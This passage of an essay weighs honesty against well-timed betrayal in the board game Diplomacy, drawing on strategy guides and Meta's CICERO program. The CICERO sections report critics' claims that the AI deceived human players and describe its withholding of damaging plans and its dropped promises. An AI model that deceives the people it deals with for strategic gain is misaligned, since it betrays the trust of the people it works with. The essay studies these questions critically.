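# Whether honesty wins in repeated negotiation games with many players

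## How Diplomacy works and what honesty means in it

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Allan Calhamer created it in 1954 and published it commercially in 1959, according to Ben James in *Winning Diplomacy* (2021), a guide to winning outright. The game has no dice or cards. Before each move, the players talk in private and can promise one another anything. Nothing enforces these promises, and all the players then move at the same time.

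Players and researchers disagree about how much honesty helps under these conditions. Meta, whose program CICERO played Diplomacy against people in 2022, said that the program did better when it told the truth, because trust brought it allies. An older view is that the best player is honest nearly all the time and betrays an ally once, when doing so gains the most. Neither view recommends frequent lying, but they differ on whether that one betrayal is worthwhile. The answer depends on how much of the game is left, who will hear of the betrayal, who can punish it, and what counts as winning.

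### The rules

Each player controls one of seven powers: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia or Turkey. Of the 75 spaces on the map, 34 are supply centres, provinces that each let their owner keep one unit (an army or a fleet). Russia starts with four units and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve centres unowned. A player who holds 18 centres, one more than half, wins outright, which players call a solo.

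A game year has two turns, Spring and Fall. *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Renegade Game Studios, 2023), the current official rulebook, gives players 30 minutes to negotiate before the first turn and 15 before each later one. They may talk privately in twos and threes, make threats, spread rumours and sign written agreements, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Players call this negotiation "press", and "no-press" games have none. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all orders are revealed together. After the Fall turn, players count their centres. Those who have gained centres may build new units, and those who have lost centres must remove units.

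All units are equally strong, so a unit attacking alone cannot dislodge one that holds its position. The attacker needs support from a nearby unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. That unit may belong to another player, and much of the bargaining is about such support. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), a paper on training programs to play the game, describes it as designed so that no player can win without help from others. But Renegade Game Studios tells new players that anyone who wants to win must eventually do without allies.

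### One promise, four outcomes

James teaches the support order with a position in eastern Europe. Germany (the German player) has an army in Prussia and wants Warsaw, a Russian supply centre occupied by a Russian army. Austria has an army in Galicia, which also borders Warsaw. Suppose Austria promises to support the German attack, Germany orders its army from Prussia to Warsaw relying on that promise, and the Russian army holds.

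| What happens in Galicia | Attack against defence in Warsaw | Result on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Austria supports the attack | 2 against 1 | Germany takes Warsaw; the Russian army must retreat or disband |
| Austria holds instead | 1 against 1 | Nothing moves |
| Austria moves to Silesia instead | 1 against 1 | Germany stays in Prussia; an Austrian army now borders Berlin and Munich |
| Austria supports, but a Russian army in Ukraine attacks Galicia | 1 against 1 | Nothing moves |

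If this is a Fall turn and nothing else changes hands, keeping the promise lets Germany build a unit and forces Russia to remove one. The move to Silesia wastes Germany's turn and also threatens Berlin and Munich, two of Germany's three home centres. If it opens an attack on them, players would call it a stab, meaning an attack on someone who had reason to expect cooperation.

In the last row, Austria kept its word and Germany failed anyway, because Russia's attack on Galicia forced the Austrian army to defend itself, which cancelled ("cut") its support. The position of the pieces is therefore poor evidence of who was honest. The orders are better evidence because every player can read them, but the promises behind them are made privately between two players. Orders can also mislead. James reports that some players write an invalid order on purpose and later claim it was a mistake. He advises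 against this, partly because few opponents believe it and those who do may conclude that the player is incompetent.

### Lies, broken promises, silence and open attacks

Austria can let Germany down in several ways that differ morally and, perhaps, in what they cost later.

Austria lies if it promises support when it has already decided on its order for Silesia. The official rulebook includes such a lie in one of its diagrams. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but orders it to hold, so neither the German army ordered there nor the fleet following it can move. Austria can also break a promise without lying. It may sincerely mean to support the attack, then hear something from Turkey in the last minute of talks and write a different order. The result for Germany is the same. Withholding means saying nothing about a plan, as when Austria doesn't mention Silesia and Germany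 doesn't ask. In an announced attack, Austria tells Germany that the army is coming.

Meta's side counts only lying as dishonest, and the way CICERO worked explains why. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues that introduced the program, describes how CICERO tied its messages to the moves it planned to make that turn. It recalculated the plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when the talks ended. A promise could therefore match the plan when CICERO sent it but no longer match by the time the orders came out. CICERO was also designed to withhold information. A filter estimated how each draft message would affect its prospects and blocked the damaging ones, such as a message telling a neighbour which of its territories CICERO was about to attack. The paper calls the resulting conduct "largely honest"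 and acknowledges that some messages contradicted the program's plans by mistake.

Answering questions on Reddit that December as MetaAI_Official, the team said CICERO might make a different move from one it had discussed, but did not set out to mislead anyone. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on the project, added that it only ever "lied" by accident. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Goff described what he treats as honest play: CICERO volunteered information only for a purpose, usually answered direct questions truthfully, and sometimes told the victim outright that it was attacking.

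James, who thinks a player seeking a solo win must eventually turn on an ally, classifies these acts differently. He counts omission as lying, but thinks it works less well than a committed falsehood because good opponents notice evasion. He reserves the word "stab" for a grievous betrayal that costs the victim territory or a critical position after they have trusted the attacker for a while. This excludes a small lie in 1901 and what he calls a hedge, a small precaution against an ally such as quietly covering a border centre. His definition depends on the victim's trust and loss, not on when the attacker decided to betray them, so a player can make a sincere promise and still stab the same ally later.

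An announced attack is honest on both accounts, but it gives up the advantage of surprise. *It Takes Two to Lie*, a study of deception among Diplomacy players, points out that a betrayal must surprise its victim to succeed.

Outside critics have judged CICERO more harshly than its makers did. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2023 survey by Park and colleagues that reported several deceptions in CICERO's games, none of which Meta's paper had flagged. The disagreement is partly about facts and probably partly about what counts as honest. A promise that CICERO drops after recalculating is honest by Meta's standard, but may well be dishonest by a standard based on what the ally had reason to expect.

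### Playing the same people again

A Diplomacy player who betrays another has to worry about facing them again, whether on the next turn, in the next game among acquaintances, or in the next game among strangers.

The same players negotiate repeatedly within a single game. James puts a typical solo win at 10 to 12 game years, or 20 to 24 rounds of talks. CICERO's league games stopped in 1908, after 16 rounds at most. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, criticised that fixed end date because he thought it favoured the program. Even when players are anonymous, they can judge each other by earlier conduct in the game, because everyone can see what Austria did in 1903 without knowing who is playing Austria.

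In clubs and tournaments, the same people also meet again in later games, under their own names. In James's experience, regulars favour one another and are more honest with one another because they expect to meet again, which can put newcomers at a disadvantage. One opponent who stabbed him explained that they wanted to preserve their relationships in the community, and the stab secured a place in the final for a better-known third player. Concern for reputation led the opponent to be loyal to that player and betray James in the same turn. James also mentions players who, once they have qualified for the final, make a point of not lying for the rest of the preliminaries, when the result no longer matters to them.

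Anonymous games remove most of this. CICERO played its 40 games in a league that hid usernames during play and allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents filled 240 seats, so the average opponent met the program about three times without being able to recognise it. It therefore had to earn trust again in each game. James recommends anonymous games to anyone who wants a solo, partly because they reduce repeat play.

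### What the score rewards

Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the previous edition of the rulebook, allowed a game to end in a solo win or in a draw shared equally by all survivors. The 2023 edition also allows a game to end after a set number of turns or hours, when the player with the most centres wins. How much a betrayal is worth depends heavily on which of these endings the players expect.

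Solos are rare. James estimates that about 30 per cent of competitive online games with press end in one, so the average player has roughly a 4 per cent chance per game. He thinks the most dangerous players may reach 25 per cent. He complains that most experienced players settle early for a three- or four-way draw and negotiate at length to rule out a stab. A player who insists on a solo has to accept more defeats and get rid of former allies.

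When a game ends without a solo, organisers need a way to divide the credit. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which proposes a more cooperative variant of the game, describes two common scoring systems. Draw-size scoring splits the pot equally among the survivors, while sum-of-squares scoring splits it in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. Under both, a solo takes everything. The table applies these two systems, and a split proportional to centres, to an example from Birsan's *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems* (2003), in which four survivors hold 17, 10, 4 and 3 centres.

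| Share of the pot | 17 centres | 10 centres | 4 centres | 3 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| In proportion to centres | 50% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Sum-of-squares | 70% | 24% | 4% | 2% |

Suppose the player with ten centres takes one from an ally who has four. Under draw-size scoring this earns nothing unless it eliminates a player, which would raise each survivor's share from 25 to 33 per cent. Under sum-of-squares, the captured centre immediately adds about four percentage points to the player's share. The leader, however, has more to gain under draw-size scoring, where an eighteenth centre raises the leader's share from 25 to 100 per cent, than under sum-of-squares, where the share rises from 70 to 100. Draw-size scoring therefore gives players no reward for small betrayals but a very large one for the betrayal that wins the game.

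Players do seem to adapt to the scoring system. *How to Play Diplomacy Part 3 Corrections* (2018), a post on a Diplomacy blog, describes people as playing merely to survive under draw-based scoring, and as playing more naturally but also more opportunistically under centre-count scoring. A contributor to the forum thread *Moderate scoring systems* found that sum-of-squares scoring left players with one or two centres almost no reason to fight on. In Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*, a tournament judge says players scramble so much for centres in the last year before a fixed cut-off that he is tempted to call tournament Diplomacy a different game. CICERO's league was broadly similar, with a turn limit and scores that depended on centres.

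Some systems also reward coming second, which Calhamer disliked. His 1974 essay *Objectives Other Than Winning* recalls a postal game that stood at 17-11-6. The player with eleven centres could have given one to the leader and finished second, but cared only about a win or a draw and so joined forces with the weakest survivor. Together they held out for a three-way draw. The choice would have been harder under the rules of the DixieCon tournament, where, by Birsan's figures, second place with 16 centres scored 134 points, the same as a four-way draw with 7. A leader in such a tournament can sincerely offer a strong rival second place, because the leader loses nothing by keeping the promise.

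All the scoring systems that *Welfare Diplomacy* reviews divide a fixed total of points, so whatever one player gains the others lose. The paper also considers a game of fixed length with no fixed total, in which each player's score grows with the square root of the number of centres they own. Players in that game might occupy the unowned centres and then leave their units in place, at least until the last turns approached.

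## The case for honest play

The case for honesty rests on players' need for partners. A player can seldom take a defended province without another's support, and can't spare many units for an attack unless some borders are quiet. Each player has six others to choose from, and players tend to work with those they believe. A player caught lying gets less support, worse information and fewer quiet borders on later turns. Over a whole game, these losses outweigh the one-time gain from the lie, so honesty does better.

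Meta AI writes on its page about CICERO that nobody wins without gaining other players' trust. Even players who don't object to lying accept much of this. In *Applying the Way of the Owl*, Thorin Munro (2006) defends lying as a legitimate tool, but thinks that anyone aiming for a solo win needs at least one alliance and probably several. He adds that an early reputation for unreliability rarely leads to lasting success. This argument holds only if someone discovers the lie while the liar can still lose other players' cooperation.

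### What Meta's team said about CICERO

In the Reddit session of December 2022, MetaAI_Official wrote that many people lie in Diplomacy but that the best players do so very rarely, because lying destroys the trust they have built. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* reports that Mike Lewis, another member of the team, said on Twitter that they had designed CICERO never to backstab intentionally, though it sometimes changed its mind. Both statements are about deliberate lies rather than broken promises.

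Goff made the stronger claim to Vice that CICERO performed better when it didn't lie. He said its language model had to overcome all the lying in the human games it learned from, and that CICERO had learned, as the best human players do, that lying is a poor strategy.

CICERO deserves less credit than this, because its language model learned from 40,408 online games with dialogue, containing about 12.9 million messages, rather than by trying lies and giving them up. To make the model speak from a plan, the team had to label each message with the moves it was about. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a labelling model only on turns in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful about their orders. The simplest labels, the moves that players went on to make, would have matched each false promise with the order that broke it. The labelling model's labels scored 97 per cent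 on a small test of how well they fitted the messages, against 77 per cent for a simpler method.

Expert raters judged 93 per cent of the unfiltered messages that the finished model wrote from a plan, across 126 situations, to be consistent with that plan. The figure was 83 per cent for a version given the board position but no plan, and 76 per cent for a version given neither. CICERO's honesty was therefore mostly a design decision. Its model for evaluating positions ignored dialogue, so it is hard to see how the program could have learned by itself how much trust it would lose by lying.

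Testing Goff's claim would require comparing results with and without lies, and he gave Vice no figures for such a comparison. Removing the link between messages and plans would not make the comparison fair. The program would then make false statements at random, and people may stop cooperating with it because it makes no sense. The team said on Reddit that it never tried such a version on people because it expected the program to frustrate them and reveal itself as an AI. Testing the older view would require a program that told the truth until one well-chosen moment and then lied. It is also unclear how much CICERO's talk contributed to its results. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) describes experiments in which restricting CICERO's messages made no significant difference to its score.

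Lying also does the liar more harm if the victim retaliates. Noam Brown, one of the team's leaders, said on Reddit that programs trained purely by playing against themselves failed to anticipate human behaviour such as retaliation, which was one reason for using human games in CICERO's training. The team did not think players should retaliate, however. Goff called revenge understandable but useless for winning, and said that CICERO, like strong human players, did not lose its temper. The program also usually remembered only a few turns of conversation, so a player who lied to it in 1902 might well have found it willing to talk in 1904.

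Munro says much the same about people. Superior players will often forgive a lie and work with the liar again when it suits them. This weakens the case for honesty among the players who are supposed to prove it. But a victim who feels no anger can still decline to rely on the liar's next promise, and Munro warns against forgiving repeat offenders. So a liar may lose less among experts than among people who hold grudges, but still loses something.

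### Why admit an attack?

According to Goff, as the team made CICERO more truthful, it became more likely to tell its victims that it was about to attack them, and sometimes how. He told Vice that the program did better even when it announced its attacks outright. He said he also announces his own attacks, because a player who hears the truth about an attack will believe him later when he says he isn't attacking.

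A made-up example shows how admitting attacks in advance makes promises of peace more credible. Suppose Austria could attack Germany on ten turns and does so on five of them. If Austria promises peace on all ten, Germany learns nothing from the promise, because the chance of an attack is 50 per cent with or without it. If Austria admits four of the five attacks, it promises peace on only six turns and breaks the promise on one. The chance of an attack after a promise of peace is then one in six, about 17 per cent, and Germany can move some units away from the border. If Austria admits all five attacks, it keeps every promise of peace, and Germany can move all of those units.

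Austria loses the element of surprise by doing this, and how much that matters depends heavily on the position. Suppose Germany plans to attack Warsaw with Austrian support. If Germany warns Russia, a Russian army in Ukraine can cut that support and make the attack fail. If Russia has no unit near enough to interfere, the warning does Germany no harm. This is consistent with Goff's statement that there was no point in lying about an attack "most of the time".

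He also argued that if an attacker tells the victim exactly which moves are coming, the victim assumes a lie, then suspects a bluff, then a double bluff, and ends up no wiser. This can be true only while the attacker has no reputation for candour. The victim sees the orders afterwards, and after two or three accurate warnings may start to believe the details and defend against them. The same trust that makes a promise of peace valuable will then put an attacker who gives warnings at a disadvantage.

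CICERO's makers gave the program its filter against damaging messages, so they did not rely entirely on Goff's view. They also found that CICERO had trouble expressing hostile plans, because people rarely state such plans honestly and it had few examples to learn from. Its record is therefore evidence for honesty combined with a good deal of discretion.

### Good allies, true blues and carebears

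Players had argued about honest styles for decades before CICERO. In *The Good Ally* (1976), Len Lakofka described a style that was becoming fashionable, in which a "good ally" never lies. Good allies may attack anyone but must announce it first, and they become allies when they say they will. Lakofka distinguished this from the "holy alliance", in which partners stay together until the end of the game.

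Lakofka describes the style in order to attack it. In his example, Russia tells Austria that they are allies and tells Turkey that war is coming, then sends an army to Silesia and neglects Rumania, the centre Russia would normally take in 1901. Russia has now warned Turkey and left its ally Austria to face Turkey alone. Lakofka expects both to attack Russia before long, and doesn't expect Austria to announce it. He thinks good allies then take offence at what is really their own mistake. Much of this is a complaint about weak tactics, since a truthful player could have taken Rumania. His point about warnings is harder to answer, because a player who gives them can't be sure of receiving any.

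In *True Blue* (1998), Vaughn Ohlman defends a less demanding rule, "If I say it, I mean it." A true blue player never does what they have expressly said they won't do. They may still surprise an ally who merely assumed something, so they must be careful about what they say. An alliance can last a single turn or most of the game. Ohlman also distinguishes being trustworthy from being trusting. Every turn, a true blue player asks how allies and enemies could destroy them, and guards against it.

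Ohlman conceded that this gives up the massive stab that many players consider part of winning, and argued that reputation is worth more. He imagined an ordinary player, Mike, who has to choose between a true blue player and an expert in misinformation at three points in a game. In the opening, both offer him good plans, but each plan would reveal which way he is going. In mid-game, they give him contradictory information. Near the end, each proposes a joint attack on everyone else that would leave Mike exposed to his partner. Each time, Mike asks whom he can trust and picks the true blue player.

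Trust becomes more valuable across these cases, since by the third Mike is risking his whole position. But Ohlman assumed that all three players had played one another before, so Mike knew the other two's reputations from the start. Ohlman also gave no results, and said he was not a star player, citing a share in a three-way draw as his recent achievement.

"Carebears" are a different group, although people often treat them as the honest players. In *How to Play Diplomacy Part 4 Deceptions* (Diplomacy Across the Board, 2018), Heathley Baines defines a carebear as someone who plays to maintain an alliance because they enjoy it. A "drawmonger" does the same for more calculating reasons, such as the scoring system or a reputation for delivering good draws. Both aim for a shared draw. Baines objects that a draw isn't a win, and that these players still mislead everyone outside the alliance by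 quietly avoiding other agreements. They can infuriate opponents, and one player started a forum thread, *The Carebear Conundrum*, to complain about pairs who settle on a joint draw as early as 1901.

Unlike a carebear, who is committed to a partner, Ohlman is committed to keeping his word. The table compares the styles with each other and with CICERO's design.

| Style | May attack a partner? | Must warn first? | May keep plans quiet? |
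|---|---|---|---|
| Good ally | Yes | Yes | Not plans to attack |
| True blue | Yes, unless they have promised not to | No | Yes |
| Carebear | No | Does not arise | Yes, towards outsiders |
| CICERO | Yes | No, though it sometimes did | Yes |

Goff's own advice fits none of these rows. In 2009, shortly after winning the Australian championship for the second year running, he complained in an article for the magazine Diplomacy World, *Taking Your Game to the Next Level*, that Diplomacy players lie far too much. The rules allow lying, he says, but baseball's rules also allow a pitcher to walk a batter on purpose, and pitchers don't do it all the time. He suggests that readers play about one game in five without any lie, omission or trick, to discover other ways of succeeding. He warns that they will find this very hard.

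In the same passage, Goff calls a lie "your most powerful weapon" and says that it should define the game. He aimed to tell no more than two per game, and only if he needed them. Elsewhere in the article, he treats supply centres and diplomatic advantages, such as trust and alliances, as two kinds of wealth that players exchange. He argues that a seventh centre matters very little compared with the trust that will bring later growth. Trust is worth nothing to a player about to lose their last centre, who should use all of it to survive. Using trust to gain an eighteenth centre is similarly worthwhile, because that centre ends the game.

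This account explains well why honesty works for most of a game and when it stops working. Goff's opinion may have hardened by the time he worked on CICERO, but he still included the qualifier "most of the time" in his remarks to Vice. Together, his statements make a strong case against the ordinary lie that gains a player a seventh centre, but a much weaker one against a lie that gains the eighteenth and wins the game.

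### Can others exploit a player who never lies?

*An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, published in The Conversation in November 2022, agrees that honesty is surprisingly effective, except when opponents know that a player will never betray them. CICERO's opponents did not know whom they were facing and probably never worked it out. The article argues that anyone who had could easily have taken advantage of CICERO.

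The objection depends on confusing two kinds of knowledge. If Germany knows that Austria will never attack, it can leave their common border empty and use those units elsewhere, perhaps eventually against Austria. Knowing only that Austria never lies doesn't make this safe, because Austria may attack if it hasn't promised not to. An honest player can stay silent, refuse to make a promise, or attack openly, though each option has drawbacks.

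Refusing to answer can reveal a plan. If Austria truthfully says "no" whenever it has no plan to attack Germany and avoids the question whenever it has one, Germany will soon learn to read evasion as a yes. To prevent this, Austria must also refuse to answer when it has no such plan, but then it can't reassure Germany, which was the main reason for being honest. By Goff's account, CICERO instead usually answered specific questions truthfully, so an opponent who recognised it could have asked about its plans every turn. The answers would have been useful but not certain, because CICERO could still change its plans.

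Refusing a promise works better with some players than with others. Baines thinks an experienced player will probably accept a reasoned "no", and may even take it as a sign of honesty. But he quotes Calhamer's observation that some players agree with everyone before the first move, even when the agreements conflict, and decide which ones to keep as they write their orders. They are betting that an early stab will hurt them less than isolation. At that stage nobody has a record within the game, and a neighbour who hears a refusal can turn to someone else at once. Refusal is therefore likely to hurt a truthful player most at the start, before they have kept promises that others can remember.

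Baines describes a player who announced his betrayals, apparently believing that this made them honest. He did so only after lulling an ally into a position where she couldn't stop him. Baines thought this was excellent play but that the announcement was a mistake, because it made the other players notice that they couldn't trust him.

This case differs from Goff's, which it seems to contradict, because Goff was describing warnings that came early enough to be useful to the victim. Baines's player kept quiet until his ally had no defence left, so he lost nothing by being candid and proved little. The onlookers learned that his statements were accurate, but also that he was a dangerous partner. A potential ally cares about both, and telling the truth about a betrayal improves only a player's reputation for accuracy.

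One online game came close to testing the objection directly. The organisers encouraged everyone to play as carebears, but the players were anonymous and nothing enforced the standard. The winner, who played Russia, explained the method in The Diplomatic Pouch's *Russia's End of Game Statement from Game Care-Bear*. Russia allied with Turkey and Germany for what was supposed to be a three-way draw. It expanded alongside both, so it could grow about twice as fast as either, and it put their units at the front and its own behind them. If an ally objected, Russia could appeal to the rule against stabbing. It also persuaded its allies to use proxies, which let one player write the orders for another's units.

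In the autumn of 1905 Turkey handed over all its units in this way. Russia looked for a winning stab but found only one that would bring it to 17 centres, one too few. With four new units at most, it would then have had 14 units against a united 17, so it kept posing as a loyal ally. By 1907 it had 11 centres and was ready to stab. Germany had become suspicious and proposed friendly-sounding moves that would have made the stab impossible. Russia stopped answering messages so that nobody could assume it had agreed. Germany set up a light defence, which prevented an immediate win, but Turkey set up none, which gave Russia a forced win the following year.

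This is the winner's own account of a single game, but it is specific about what went wrong for the allies. Russia gained little from Turkey's truthfulness. It exploited Turkey's belief in other players' promises, and the empty provinces and borrowed units that came with that belief. Under Ohlman's rule, Turkey could have kept every promise and still guarded its centres. Germany had a harder choice. By the winner's account, a serious defence would have meant breaking with the alliance, so Germany had to either insult its partners or trust them. A carebear's loyalty makes that choice harder than honesty alone would.

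The same player also entered a companion game in which everyone expected treachery, again playing Russia and opening with a similar alliance. The player won it in 1907, a year earlier than the game against the supposed carebears. The player was more on edge in the treacherous game, but found that deceiving the carebears took much longer to prepare, because every idea that might later help the stab had to seem harmless when the allies first heard it. The player began preparing the final betrayal in 1901.

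## The case for a rare, well-timed betrayal

The winner of the carebear game passed for a loyal ally for about six years and then attacked. Many Diplomacy writers recommend a similar approach to players who want a solo. Gene Prosnitz wrote in *Alliance-Breaking, Double-Crossing and the Balance of Power Principle* (October 1967) that he tried to be completely truthful in about 95 per cent of his dealings and hoped other players would notice. In the other 5 per cent, he deceived them without restraint.

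Goff took a similar position in 2009, aiming for no more than two lies a game. Both men think small lies waste trust. But Prosnitz expects to use up that trust on one large betrayal, which he times according to what the victim can still do in response.

### How an honest record makes a betrayal pay

Richard Sharp, in *The Game of Diplomacy* (1978), advises players to promise only what they can carry out, and to keep their word as long as they lose nothing by it. Others may think such a player weak, but they will also come to expect the truth and grow careless, which is when the player should betray them. In *The Art Of Diplomacy*, Sharp advises telling the truth "nearly always", so that the one lie comes as a shock.

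Trust affects where the victim of a betrayal puts units. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, reports that many players hold back one unit, and later perhaps two, in case an ally attacks. Those who hold back none can lose everything to a betrayal. A known liar's neighbours guard their borders, so the liar can seldom take much by surprise. Someone who has kept every promise for years may find three or four of an ally's centres empty. The trust that Goff and Ohlman value is therefore just as useful to a player who plans to break it, because that player gets the ally's help for most of the game and can take the ally's undefended provinces at the end.

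In *How to Lie Diplomatically*, Dave White describes betraying an ally in a game of Diplomacy. White played Austria, and his ally, Russia, was a man he had introduced to the game months earlier and had already stabbed many times. White kept every agreement for three game years, even when Russia didn't, while Russia's units spread further out. Then he broke all the agreements in one move. Russia's player told him afterwards that he would have done the same.

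The story suggests that a bad record need not last, since three years of good conduct persuaded someone who had good reason to be careful. But that record had also hurt White. He says that for about five games before this one, nobody would talk to him and his neighbours attacked him on the first move.

Sharp's model player is Steve Doubleday, perhaps the most successful face-to-face player he had met. Doubleday was friendly, gave novices good advice, and stabbed at the one moment when the victim could neither defend nor retaliate. Several victims, Sharp among them, trusted him again in later games. Sharp couldn't remember Doubleday losing any game that Sharp had watched or played in. But Doubleday seems to have been unusually likeable, and players without his charm may not get a second chance so easily.

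### Why these writers reject habitual lying

White compares the constant liar to the boy who cried wolf. Lying works once or twice, then opponents either ignore what the liar says or stop talking to them. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* give beginners the same warning. Brian Cannon writes in *"Trust Me" (And Other Tall Tales)* that before any lie, he reminds himself that the victim will probably find out soon and that he may later need this person as an ally. He therefore lies only when it brings him much closer to a win or a strong draw.

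Sharp is harsher about players who stab for pleasure, whatever the consequences. Nobody can plan around them, and he thinks the other players should eliminate them, which they usually do.

He is less consistent about whether a stab needs a lie. He opens his chapter on negotiation by saying that only a "big lie" makes a stab possible, but closes it by saying that lies merely irritate people and that a good player hides a plan behind ambiguous moves. He also says players may lie as much as they like about the reasons for their moves, but not about the moves themselves. A false reason is still a lie, though a safer one, because the victim can check a promised move against the orders but can't check a motive that way.

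Cannon prefers to persuade with true reasons. Playing Russia, he wanted a fleet in position to attack Turkey, so he asked his Turkish ally to let it through Constantinople. He argued that their alliance was among the strongest on the board and that the fleet would be more useful at the front than idle in the Black Sea. Both points were correct, and Turkey agreed. Cannon withheld, in the sense used for Austria and Warsaw, that Austria was gone and that Italy would now be an equally good partner and easier to stab.

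Lies about somebody else are harder to catch. In *Repeating What You Never Heard*, Mark Berch recounts a postal game in which he played France and wanted to keep England and Germany apart. Germany had sent him a detailed plan for a joint attack on England. Berch guessed that Germany had sent England a matching plan for an attack on France, and casually told Germany, falsely, that England had passed it on to him. His guess was right, so Germany believed him and was annoyed with England during the talks at the end of 1901.

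Berch argues that people discount what a player says about himself because it is usually self-serving, whereas gossip about a third party seems more reliable. The orders would never have exposed this lie. Only a frank conversation between Germany and England could have, and the lie made that conversation less likely. In *DIPLOMACY*, Edi Birsan discusses a variant in which a player tells Germany something false in the hope that Germany will repeat it to England. Birsan points out that this risks losing Germany's trust as well as England's.

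Birsan's other techniques make a lie less damaging once the victim discovers it. A player might deny any plan to enter Sweden "as that opens Denmark to an English convoy", which is a real danger. If the player goes there after all, they can claim to have decided that England wasn't coming. Or a player can mislead a victim early in the talks and admit to a change of mind just before the deadline, too late for the victim to find help. Birsan concedes that even this is risky for the relationship. He also says that the great games contain very few lies, and fewer stabs than Diplomacy's reputation suggests, so he supports keeping betrayal rare more than he supports betrayal itself.

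### Tests for a good stab

The simplest test of a stab is how much it gains. Calhamer advises against stabbing for one unit, and says to stab only when you can overwhelm the victim. But he also shows that a single centre can make a large difference. If Austria has five units to Germany's four and takes one German centre, the count becomes six to three, and Austria can send two units against each German one. So it is better to judge a stab by the balance of forces it leaves than by the number of centres alone.

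A second test is whether the victim can retaliate. Keith Hazelton's golden rule in *To Stab or Not To Stab?* is never to stab unless you are sure that your opponent can't. Prosnitz wants a stab to cripple the victim beyond recovery, because then it no longer matters whether the victim would trust him again. Lakofka, who rejected the good ally's rule against lying, also dismissed stabs that only weaken the victim. He wanted a stab to add centres, secure a draw or win, or cripple the victim, and expected it to bring a long-term gain.

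The other players also have to let the stabber get away with it. Hazelton thinks a stab is probably not worth the effort if it turns everyone else against the stabber. Prosnitz asks how it will change the other players' opinion of the stabber. If the game continues, the stabber needs at least one of them as a reliable ally.

Sharp learned this in a postal game as Germany. He and Italy were successfully attacking France, but he began to fear that Italy would gain more. France proposed that Sharp call off his attack and turn on Russia instead, and Sharp agreed. But France had more to gain by betraying Sharp, so he telephoned Italy to say that Sharp was abandoning him and suggested that Italy withdraw too. France evidently warned Russia as well, because Russia met Sharp's attack with ease. Italy's fleet sailed away, French armies invaded Germany from behind, and Sharp never recovered.

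The final test is whether the stab leads to a solo. In *Stabbing Made Easy*, Doug Beyerlein approves of stabs that guarantee the win and opening stabs that quickly cripple a neighbour. Between those stages, he advises against stabbing an ally for two or three centres, because the attacker also loses the benefit of the ally's position against everyone else. James says a good stab comes with a plan for the next two or three turns and a way to make further gains.

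Calhamer estimates roughly when a solo is close by dividing the leader's units by the number of centres still needed. With nine units, the leader needs nine more centres and can send one unit against each, which is rarely enough. With 12 units the ratio is two to one, and with 14 it is three and a half to one. He expects the rush for the win to begin at about 14, or possibly 12.

Prosnitz opposes betrayals in the first year, while Beyerlein approves of some. Prosnitz describes a game in which Austria allied with Italy, Russia and Turkey before the first move and immediately betrayed two of them. Austria gained some ground, but Russia soon retaliated with a false deal and nearly destroyed Austria. This example doesn't refute Beyerlein, because Austria's betrayals hadn't crippled anyone.

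Calhamer and Sharp also differ on the best season for a stab. Calhamer recommends Fall for any attack that can take centres at once, because the victim then loses units before the next move. Sharp prefers Spring, when fewer people are on guard, and James agrees that experts often cover their centres in Fall. But the victim of a Spring stab gets one turn to respond before losing any centres.

### One attack, two results

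A made-up position shows how the tests work. Late in a game, three players remain. England has 15 centres: its three home centres, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, St Petersburg, Holland, Belgium, the three French home centres, Spain, Portugal and Tunis. Its ally Germany has five (Kiel, Berlin, Munich, Warsaw and Moscow), and Turkey has the other 14.

All five German armies are in Warsaw, Moscow, Ukraine, Galicia and Livonia, holding off Turkey in the east. Kiel, Berlin and Munich are empty, and no German or Turkish unit is next to them. England has fleets in Denmark and the Baltic Sea and an army in Burgundy. It has promised to use the Baltic fleet this turn to carry an army to Prussia, where the army could join the fight against Turkey. The plan makes sense, and Germany has no reason to doubt it.

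On a Fall turn, England instead orders its fleets to Kiel and Berlin and its army to Munich. Nothing can stop them, and if England's other twelve units keep the centres it already has, it finishes with 18 and wins. Calhamer found that five English winners in postal games had almost identical empires, usually made up of these same centres.

Now suppose Turkey, not England, holds Marseilles and Tunis, so England has 13 centres and Turkey 16. Everything in and around Germany is the same, and England gives the same three orders.

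| Test | Turkey starts with 14 centres | Turkey starts with 16 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Centres taken | 3 | 3 |
| Germany's centres afterwards | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Another ally ready? | Not needed | No, because only Turkey is left |
| Solo? | Yes, England has 18 | No, England and Turkey have 16 each |

The second stab passes the first two tests as easily as the first stab does, and it improves England's score on Calhamer's ratio from 2.6 to 8. But it will probably let Turkey win, because Germany's armies had kept Turkey from winning and Germany now has to remove three of the five. Turkey needs two more centres, and Germany's last two, Warsaw and Moscow, are on the Turkish front, while England's new units will start in the British Isles. Calhamer also observes that small powers who expect to lose usually attack whoever they think has behaved worst, so Germany may not try very hard to keep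 Turkey out.

A smaller change would also have made the winning version fail. If Germany had kept one army in Munich instead of sending it to Livonia, the English army, attacking alone, couldn't have dislodged it, and England would have stopped at 17. Germany would have kept Munich, Warsaw and Moscow, which are landlocked, so the English fleets in Kiel and Berlin couldn't have entered them or supported an attack on them. England might still have won later, but it would have done better to keep its word for another year and encourage Germany to send that last army east.

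### Why an alliance between two ambitious players has to end

A solo win in Diplomacy takes 18 of the 34 supply centres, so only one player can achieve it. If two allies both want a solo win, at least one will be disappointed, and both know this from the start. Players of So Long Sucker, a four-player bargaining game with a single winner, face the same problem.

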